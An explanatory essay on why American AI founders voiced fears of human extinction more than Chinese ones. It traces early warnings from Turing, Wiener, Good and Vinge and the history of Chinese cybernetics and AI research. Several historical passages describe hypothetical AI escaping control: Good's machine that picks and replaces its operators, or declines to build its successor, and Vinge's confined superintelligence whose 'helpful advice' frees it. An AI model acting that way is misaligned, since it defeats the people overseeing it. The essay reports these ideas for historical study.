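# Why the founders of AI companies worried about human extinction in the West more than in China

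## What is being compared

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, but the founders of their leading companies have spoken very differently about its dangers. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution in Washington, illustrates the contrast in *China is scared of AI* with a quotation from Sam Altman. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, Altman wrote that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Chan writes that neither the founders of Chinese AI companies nor China's political leaders issue warnings of this kind, and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence is not central to Chinese AI policy or tech culture. He attributes this mainly to a belief in China that the dangerous stage of the technology is still far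 away.

Altman's line is old, but American founders still talk this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, did not plan to attend that meeting, according to an unnamed source in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article also gives a more careful version of Chan's claim, that the heads of China's leading developers have "rarely" said in public that AI systems might themselves deceive people, evade control or cause a catastrophe.

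"Rarely" is more accurate. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu, joined Chinese and Western scientists in signing a statement on lines that AI development should not cross, as Matt Sheehan describes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Signing a joint statement takes less conviction than writing one's own essay, but it still expresses concern publicly. Chan's remark about politicians also needs qualifying, since he himself reports that Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI in July 2026. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers warn about, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The difference to explain is therefore in how much founders worried about human extinction, not in how much the two countries worried about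 AI overall.

### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity might otherwise have become. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, warned a conference in Hong Kong that AI models would soon have enough skill in biology for bad actors to do harm with them, and that Chinese companies that release their models openly must take this seriously. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported his remarks in *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*. This is a grave warning from inside a leading Chinese company, but it concerns people who misuse AI, and Yao did not talk about extinction. He is also not a founder, but an employee who joined Tencent in 2025.

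*General-purpose AI* is built to handle many kinds of task rather than one, such as recognising faces. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a more ambitious idea with no settled definition. Here it means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, which is close to the usage in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump uses "super intelligence" more loosely, as another name for AI in general.

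The remaining terms fit together into an argument. If AI systems become good enough to do AI research, they would produce better systems, which would do the next round of research, and so on. This process is called *recursive self-improvement*. If each round goes faster than the one before, capability might rise very quickly in an *intelligence explosion*, and people would have little time to examine what they had made. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. *Loss of control* is the situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop a system. A badly aligned system that had escaped control could destroy humanity without hating anyone, merely because people were in the way of some other goal. Altman thought this scenario the most probable in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the 2015 essay that Chan quotes. A person can accept some of these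 steps and reject others. For example, someone who expects AGI but thinks progress will be gradual has much less reason to fear a sudden catastrophe.

"Control" has other meanings in Chinese discussions that are easy to confuse with this one but don't imply a machine that nobody can switch off. For years senior Communist Party leaders repeated that AI must be "controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control of the technology. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that present-day neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, are unpredictable.

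### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes the most confusion of this sort because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually suggests accidents and runaway systems, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and stolen software. A Chinese writer can use *anquan* for all of these and for the political security of the state. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant.

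Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and their choices can look arbitrary. One draft Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services has *anquan* twice in its title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as part of "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety" in its *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The choice can also hide what a speaker is worried about. When the investor and computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang called in September 2026 for more spending on keeping AI under control, Yicai Global's English headline was *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, which a reader searching only for "AI safety" would miss.

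The opposite mistake is to assume that "AI safety" in a Chinese document refers to AI escaping human control. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, examined the standards that China's internet regulator issued in 2025, apparently including the final version of the one that CSET translated. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, checks whether a model treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to unity. Colville concludes that Western observers who see agreement on AI safety are often misled by the shared phrase.

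Sheehan is one of the observers Colville has in mind, but his claim is more modest. In an interview with the China Media Project, he agreed that Party statements on the *anquan* of AI used to be mostly about ideology and content, and said that the usage had recently moved closer to the Western one. His best evidence is a Party decision of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biological hazards, while the decision deals with online content in a separate section. This is good evidence about that clause, but it doesn't count against Colville's reading of the standards, because the same government can use the word in both senses within a year.

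### Three kinds of founder

"Founder" is nearly as ambiguous. It can mean the people who started AI as an academic discipline, such as Alan Turing in Britain, John McCarthy in the United States, and Zhang Bo in China, who helped set up an AI research group at Tsinghua in 1978. It can also mean people who started companies or institutes to build general-purpose AI, as Altman, Amodei and Liang did. China also has influential senior scientists who built up its national research system. One is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He left the United States for Tsinghua in 2004 and created an elite class whose graduates have founded leading start-ups. Another is Gao Wen, who directs a major state laboratory and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

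Chan's contrast is sharpest among the founders of companies and institutes and nearly vanishes among senior scientists. In October 2023, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-authored a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that referred explicitly to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in its history of China's AI safety association, traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, so it was not suddenly adopted from the West.

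Sheehan writes that company executives often dominate the debate over AI policy in the United States, while in China the government consults academics, and business leaders are neither as eager nor as able to shape public opinion. American and Chinese founders therefore do the same job but have very different public roles. Comparing them is still worthwhile because founders decide what their companies build, but the comparison is a poor guide to opinion in China as a whole.

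The categories also overlap. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed non-profit institute established in 2018, was among the first organisations in China to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its chairman and former president, Huang Tiejun, is a professor at Peking University and could be classed with either the institute-builders or the senior scientists. Chan's sentence is about companies, and the contrast weakens when institutes such as Huang's are included.

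### Belief, statement, motive and conduct

The claim that a founder "worried about extinction" may describe a private belief, or only a public statement. It may also describe a *founding motive*, which is a reason for starting the organisation that the founders recorded at or before its start. An *origin story*, by contrast, is the account that an organisation or its critics give afterwards. Or the claim may be about conduct, such as how much money and staff the organisation puts into safety research, what it publishes, and whether it ever delays a product.

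Huang's public position did not match his institute's research. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. This was about as strong a statement as any Western founder made that year. But his institute has not been a major producer of AI safety research, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter *Logogram*.

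Private belief is the hardest of these to observe. Outsiders got a rare glimpse in July 2026, when a transcript of remarks by Liang leaked. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, describes him as pursuing an ultimate goal in AI, with little interest in short-term gains. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reports that the company suspended a funding round after posts about his comments on DeepSeek's reliance on American Nvidia chips and on China's lag in AI went viral. Those subjects are sensitive for reasons unrelated to extinction, but a Chinese founder who watched this happen would have learned to be careful about speaking candidly in general.

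### Weighing the evidence

Documents from the time are better evidence of founders' motives than later recollections. By the time a company is famous, its founders have investors, rivals and regulators to think about, and their memories may adjust accordingly. At the Security Council in September 2026, Altman complained that some AI builders had said things "so dystopian that they sound like the plot of bad science-fiction movies", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Someone who knew only that speech would not guess what he wrote in his 2015 essay. The essay's date also matters because it appeared before OpenAI existed, according to *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on the discussion forum LessWrong.

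An early statement is not necessarily sincere, though. In June 2015 Altman told a conference audience that AI would most likely end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes the line from a Business Insider report. The quotation shows what Altman was willing to say at the time, but not how far he was joking. Talk of the apocalypse may also help a founder who wants attention, recruits or donations.

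In China, by contrast, the pressure is often to say less. Prudent people there avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may simply repeat a message on instruction, as the *Logogram* essay acknowledges. But experts have considerable room to speak when the leadership has not settled its view, and the essay treats what they say then as some indication of what they think. The essay also gives good reason to doubt that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk only to impress foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, many are from speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It is more plausible that some scientists want to be seen among the world's far-sighted thinkers, and the essay suggests this is most likely where their interest is recent and thin.

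It is unclear how tightly China restricts public discussion of human extinction from AI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) suggests that officials "may" be silencing pessimists, and reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, but this doesn't show that they censor talk of extinction. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* reported, under a headline about a "doomsday warning", three Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade; Cowhig (2026) translates the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The topic is therefore not taboo, but a Chinese newspaper's report of American alarm about American AI doesn't show that a Chinese founder could say the same of his own product. Public optimism has to be interpreted as carefully as silence. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that what foreigners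 call Chinese "enthusiasm" for AI is a response that people have learned, through decades of upheaval, to regard as the only permissible one.

Gao Wen's public statements, for example, leave his views unclear. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote in a paper that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In 2024 he called AGI a distant possibility. After American executives called for a slowdown in 2026, he told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear is no reason to restrict it, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report several steps removed from the speech. He may have changed his mind or aligned himself with official policy. He may also have believed all along that AGI would be extremely dangerous but is a long way off. That would fit with his support,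 even in Hong Kong, for limits on systems that might change their own goals.

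## Early warnings in Britain and the United States, 1950 to 1999

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, described an intelligence explosion in a 1959 report, 62 years before Gao Wen and his co-authors wrote about the idea. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The passage appears in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe.

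The timeline starts well before computers. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and urged people to destroy them all. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. Luke Muehlhauser compiled the timeline while running the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit concerned about the same danger. He was looking for forerunners, so he left out people who thought hard about intelligent machines and did not fear them, including several founders of the discipline.

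### Turing and Wiener

Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis of computing, raised the subject as a guest on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Butler for what that might look like.

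In another passage from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered turning off the power at strategic moments to keep the machines subservient. Even then, he thought, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He foresaw loss of control, but he described the harm as one to human pride and did not say in either passage that people would die out.

Norbert Wiener gave a much fuller account of how things might go wrong. He was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Cybernetics also had a place in the beginnings of AI in China. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

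Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move, a numerical weight, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games to work out which weights would have matched the wins best. It then plays with the new weights, which no human chose. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

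Wiener thought that machines like this were dangerous chiefly because they were fast. People might eventually understand what a machine was doing, but only after it had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know until too late that he should use it.

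A machine can also do harm without malice. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making a huge stock of unsellable bottles. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could let it learn from real ones. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win by those rules. He concluded that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is an early statement of what people now call the alignment problem. The danger depends on the machine acting too fast for anyone to correct it, or on its actions being irreversible, and Wiener's worst case also required nuclear weapons.

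### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

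Samuel's reply fairly answers one part of Wiener's article, the comparison of intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. A Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone gave him an order, whereas a program for making bottles has none. But the reply doesn't address Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions and would do so whether or not it had a will. The idea of "subsidiary intentions" doesn't remove this danger either, because a machine that works out its own steps towards a goal may choose one that its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

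Samuel gave Fortune magazine a better argument a few years later. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his view that the checkers program beat him only through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This was a considerable concession to Wiener, since nobody can check years of analysis in a few seconds. Samuel also expected programs that would modify their own rules, and even machines that would design more powerful machines. But his main argument was that people would have to understand intelligence better before they could show machines how to do these things, so control would grow along with capability.

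That expectation, though reasonable in 1964, has not held up well. The developers of today's leading AI systems train neural networks on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out rules for thinking, and they often cannot explain why a network gives a particular answer. Samuel did acknowledge that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers, but he guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

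Burck also cited other people's estimate that a copy of the brain would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each of its 10 billion cells and 1 cent for each connection. But his own average of 100 connections per cell gives a total of about $10 billion. The larger figure would require every cell to connect to every other. Modern neural networks are not copies of the brain, but people can build them without first understanding how they will work, which Samuel thought very unlikely.

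Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a 1952 article in which a calmer Wiener had argued that computers would always be severely limited, and he criticised it for expecting too little of them. He was therefore more optimistic than Wiener about both what computers could do and how safe they were. But twenty years without harm were weak evidence against Wiener, because few computers in 1981 learned for themselves or acted without people checking their work. In a covering letter, Samuel wrote that he feared recent progress would have made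 Wiener's obsession much worse.

### Good's argument

Wiener's machines were dangerous at a fairly modest level of ability. Good asked what would happen if a machine became better than people at everything the mind does, including the design of machines. The famous version of his argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it goes roughly like this:

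1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

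Good's definition does not show that anyone can build such a machine, but if someone did, it could by definition design machines better than any human engineer. The intelligence explosion does not follow as easily, because such a machine may still be unable to improve itself much, or each improvement may be smaller or take longer than the last.

Whether the explosion happens depends on how the difficulty of each improvement compares with the added ability to make it. Suppose that intelligence could be measured in points and that the first redesign adds 10. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If instead every redesign adds 10 points, and the first takes a year and each later one half as long as the one before, then on paper the machine gets through infinitely many redesigns in two years. Physical limits would stop it somewhere,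 but perhaps far above human intelligence. Good's premises do not answer this empirical question, although he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

Good (1962) had tried to answer this question three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would then need only "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The argument depends on that small increase. Progress will continue past the human level if exceptional intelligence costs only slightly more than ordinary intelligence, but it may stop there if each step up costs far more than the last.

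Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise and "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. But he thought the odds were against a ceiling, and guessed that the whole development would come in 1978. One of the book's editors added that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might defeat even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

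Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it enlarge itself instead.

People often leave out his condition about docility when they quote him. The writer James Barrat complains in a book extract on Gizmodo that it is almost always omitted, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it. The condition is also strange, because Good expected the machine to *tell* us how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any independent means of control.

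By 1970 Good was less relaxed about this. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He called for an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

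None of this made him want to wait. His 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1962 he had expected such machines to transform medicine and even give useful political advice. He wanted there eventually to be only one, under the United Nations. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to join together, which might lead to world government.

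An author named Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, took a darker view of the same rivalry in 1966. Cade argued that somebody would sooner or later build a superior machine, because a country led by one would soon dominate the others. The other great powers would then have to hand their decisions to machines of their own or submit to a country that had already done so. This argument is much closer to the way people talk about an AI race now than Good's idea that the Cold War might end in a merger of machines.

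### What the discipline's founders thought

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, who made AI an academic discipline in the United States, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1955. Their proposal gave the field its name. They listed self-improvement among seven topics for study and thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, but they did not mention any danger. The proposal was a request for money, so this omission does not show what they privately believed.

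The American pioneers pressed ahead cheerfully even though they expected very capable machines within their own working lives. Burck reports that Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and still stood by this in 1964. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and looked forward to an era that problem-solving machines would "quite possibly" dominate. This complicates Chan's view that Chinese founders are calm because dangerous AI seems far away. Expecting powerful AI soon may be necessary for this kind of worry, but it was not enough to make these pioneers worry.

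One reason may be that they thought of computers as tools, whose dangers came from their users. U.S. News & World Report printed the opinion of Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, next to *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, its interview with Wiener. "You can never stop these things", Fano said, and he compared progress to a river that people can only channel. He said a computer was like a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning.

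Other researchers worried that computers might make bad decisions. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that computers were "shallowly motivated" and would be unsafe judges of social or military questions, because they could deal only with situations their programmers had foreseen. Two scientists in Seattle, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, warned in *Science* that military computers might react before the people nominally in charge could decide anything. These concerns have much in common with Wiener's but little with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

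McCarthy and Minsky came to see a problem with AI decades after they had started building it, and neither had started because of that problem. By 1976 McCarthy expected intelligent machines to bring dangers, though different ones from those in science fiction. He thought it would be a mistake to give programs human-like motives, and preferred machines that obeyed and fully described the consequences of each course of action to their users. This would work well for the bottle factory, whose owner could foresee the unsold stock and reject the plan. It helps much less when the consequences are too many to describe or the machine must act at once. In 1984 Minsky wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge, which Muehlhauser lists among works on machines whose goals have unintended results.

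### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was an enthusiastic advocate of machines taking over from people. The title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he acknowledged that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. But he thought we had very little choice, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a static culture, and only a fast-growing one had any chance of lasting forever.

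Moravec's argument is about the survival of a culture, and he did not much mind if machines carried it on. Readers who share that attitude can take his book as a promise, but anyone who cares most about the survival of actual people will find in it a forecast of human extinction and a reason to hurry towards it.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, was more frightened. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) borrowed the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress accelerating. Vinge considered intelligence greater than ours essential to the idea, and he quoted Good's argument to explain how it might arrive. He expected people to have the means to create it within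 thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Good's date of 1978 had already passed, so there was no particular reason to trust a new one. Still, most younger readers could expect to be alive in 2030, so the date gave them something to plan around. Vinge also gave them little hope of confining such a machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

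People on internet mailing lists took up these ideas in the 1990s, and the Singularity Institute later based its mission on them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's 1965 paper, cites Vinge on the singularity, and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Readers who came to the subject this way encountered hope and fear together, often in the same author's work. Good had written about both an end to disease and the possible extermination of humanity, and Moravec had written about a culture that might live forever without humans.

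If Good was right, the first ultraintelligent machine would determine almost everything that came after it, and if Cade was right, somebody would build it whatever anyone else thought. Refusing to take part would then accomplish very little, so a reader who feared the outcome had a reason to want to be involved in building the machine.

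## How AI research began in China, 1956 to 2012

Norbert Wiener went to Tsinghua University in Beijing for a year as a visiting professor in 1935, long before he warned the readers of *Science* about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct. He lectured on mathematics and tried to build an early analogue computer. According to Wang Hongzhe's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, Hua Luogeng attended the lectures and later set up a state laboratory for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. But the missile engineer Qian Xuesen did the most to establish Wiener's cybernetics in China.

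### Cybernetics for a planned country

Qian had advised the US Air Force in the 1940s, until American authorities suspected him of communist sympathies. He wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) during four years of partial house arrest. The book is about control by feedback. *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (Palladium, 2022) gives the example of a guided missile, in which a controller receives information about the missile's speed and pitch, sends corrections to the steering mechanisms, and then measures their effect. Qian extended the theory to large systems with many interacting parts.

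The Chinese name for cybernetics, *kongzhilun* (控制论), means "theory of control", and control in this sense is something an engineer achieves by good design. Qian's book came out six years before Wiener's warning in *Science*, so he could not have read the warning and ignored it.

The Americans let Qian go in 1955 in exchange for 11 captured pilots. On the ship home he talked with Xu Guozhi, a mathematician who was also returning, about using operations research to run a socialist economy. He thought the field could develop more fully there than it had in the United States. In 1956 they started China's first operations research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body. Six years later Qian recruited two specialists to set up the country's first cybernetics laboratory, to serve national defence. He drew a third of its scholars from the social sciences, because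 his time with the US Air Force had taught him that strategic planning needed them as well as mathematicians. The state funded this work because it wanted better weapons and a better-run economy.

It is debatable whether any of this was AI. Urbanomic's *Between the Human and the Machinic* notes that textbooks are beginning to treat Qian's cybernetics as part of the history of Chinese AI, and warns against taking his importance to it for granted. The warning is sensible, since steering a missile is a different problem from building a machine that reasons. But Qian did campaign for AI research in the early 1980s. He was also an early example of a recurring pattern in Chinese AI, in which a scientist persuaded the leadership that a technique would strengthen the country and the state then paid for it.

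China's leaders already supported science in January 1956, when Premier Zhou Enlai called on the nation to "march towards science". A planning committee then drew up a twelve-year programme. *AI in China*, a study of research trends in Chinese journals by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, reports that the committee added emergency measures for computing, semiconductors, radio electronics, automation and remote control. The list did not include AI, which barely existed as a field anywhere, as the Dartmouth workshop met only that summer.

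With the help of Soviet experts, the Academy built China's first electronic computer in 1958. A year later it had one that could perform 10,000 operations per second. The Soviet Union recalled its experts in 1960, and they took most of their documents and equipment with them. The Academy cancelled 21 research projects as a result, but kept every project on computing and semiconductors.

### "Idealist pseudoscience"

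The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies in the Party and society, did much more damage. Most research stopped, and Cao and colleagues find that scientific publication reached its lowest point in 1967.

China's first proposal for an AI policy came in these years from engineers who worked with steel mills. ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972* tells the story of one of them, Jiang Xinsong. During a political campaign in the late 1950s, the authorities sent him to do hard labour in the countryside. Their file on him recorded a remark that much of what the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* printed was untrue. During the Cultural Revolution he avoided being sent to the countryside again because a mill at Anshan, in the north-east, needed him to maintain a steel-rolling machine, the only one of its kind in China.

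Jiang and two colleagues read whatever they could find about AI in the reading room of the Shenyang Institute of Automation. In 1972 they wrote a petition, *On Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which asked the government to invest in automation and described robots as an important sign of a country's industrial strength. Their superiors at the Academy were sympathetic but politically constrained. When the three men tried to interest other industries in 1973, many people told them that robots were closer to science fiction than to reality.

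Soon afterwards, a new political campaign gave AI's opponents a more dangerous accusation. Radical students and scholars denounced AI and robotics in magazines as "idealist pseudoscience". In Marxist vocabulary, idealism is the doctrine that mind is more fundamental than matter, and the Party officially rejects it. One magazine article declared that nobody could manufacture intelligence. It argued that if artificial things could create intelligence, something more intelligent than humans would be "bound to appear".

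The writer apparently thought this conclusion was so absurd that it refuted the idea of AI. I. J. Good had drawn much the same conclusion but took it as a forecast. The Chinese writer thought such machines were impossible, so he did not consider what they might do to people.

The article was also openly political. It called Soviet scientists traitors for promoting AI and urged readers to oppose Deng Xiaoping, the reformist leader whom the radicals hated. "Pseudoscience" was a useful label in such disputes. Xin Bing (1975) applied it to parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar powers, in *批判伪科学"心灵学"的泛滥与超级大国的没落*, an article in a leading Chinese science journal. Xin presented the subject's popularity in the United States and the Soviet Union as a symptom of their decline. Parapsychology deserved the label much more than AI did, but both became targets because they were foreign interests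 that seemed to make the mind mysterious.

The campaign set Jiang's work back by several years. It may also have discouraged speculation about future machines, but that is harder to establish. An AI researcher who predicted in 1980 that machines would surpass humans would have been repeating the claim that radicals had used to discredit the subject, so it was safer to talk about useful tools. The national science plan of 1978 described computers as "auxiliary tools for memory, computation, and logical reasoning", but most governments would use similar language for a technology they intended to fund, whether or not anyone had attacked it.

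The attacks did not end all speculation either. In the 1980s Qian was one of the main promoters of research into paranormal abilities, the kind of work that Xin had ridiculed. Qian had founded the country's missile programme and could evidently support very strange ideas without losing his influence, but a younger scientist without his reputation might reasonably have been more careful.

### Who paid for the revival

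Mao died in 1976, and the new leadership wanted to catch up with the rest of the world. At the National Science Conference in March 1978, Deng, by then back in power, described science and technology as productive forces, a Marxist way of saying that they create wealth. His speech mentioned electronic computers, cybernetics and automation. More than 1,000 scientists helped draft that year's national plan, and AI became an official research area at Jiang's institute.

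The mathematician Wu Wenjun received one of the conference's major awards for a method of proving geometric theorems by machine, according to Zhangyue's *The Development History of AI in China*. Wu's method turns geometry into algebra. Suppose A is the point (0, 0), B is (2, 0), and P is (*x*, *y*). If P lies on the vertical line halfway between A and B, then *x* − 1 = 0. The theorem to prove is that P is equally far from A and B, which means *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − 2)² + *y*². This simplifies to 4(*x* − 1) = 0. The left side is a multiple of *x* − 1, the expression in the hypothesis, so dividing by *x* − 1 leaves no remainder, which proves the theorem.

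More interesting theorems involve many equations with many unknowns. Wu's procedure rearranges the hypotheses so that each one introduces a new unknown, then divides the conclusion by them in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in special cases such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line. The procedure requires no insight into geometry, so a computer can carry it out.

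In 2004 Wu named his sponsors as the science ministry, the Academy and the national funding committee. He called the larger project "mathematical mechanization", which aimed to let machines take over routine mathematical labour. *AI in China* (2008), a survey in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, reports that Chinese researchers had extended mechanised methods to a class of equations with practical uses. A program that uses these methods may be extremely good at algebra, but it has no goals beyond the problem it is given and takes no actions in the world. Someone who spent a career on such programs would have had little reason to think about losing control of AI.

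Zhang Bo's 1978 group at Tsinghua covered intelligent control as well as AI, so it worked on machines that act in the world. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he spent two years at the University of Illinois for this work. Tsinghua opened a laboratory for intelligent technology and systems in 1987, which Zhang later directed. The science ministry authorised regular assessments of the laboratory, which received the top grade in all three between 1990 and 2003, according to Tsinghua University's *Key Laboratory of Intelligence Technology and System*. Zhang therefore had to satisfy panels of experts working for the state. Decades later he became one of China's more persistent voices on the risks of AI.

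The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence was founded in September 1981 in Changsha, a provincial capital far from Beijing. In its early years it worked to make the field respectable. At the founding conference the economist Yu Guangyuan led a large symposium on how people should think about AI, and told the audience that it was a new science which "we should actively support". Some institutions were slow to support it. In 1986 Tsinghua's university council discussed a proposed AI textbook three times before it approved the book for publication. The council may have hesitated because some of the old suspicion of AI remained, or out of ordinary academic caution.

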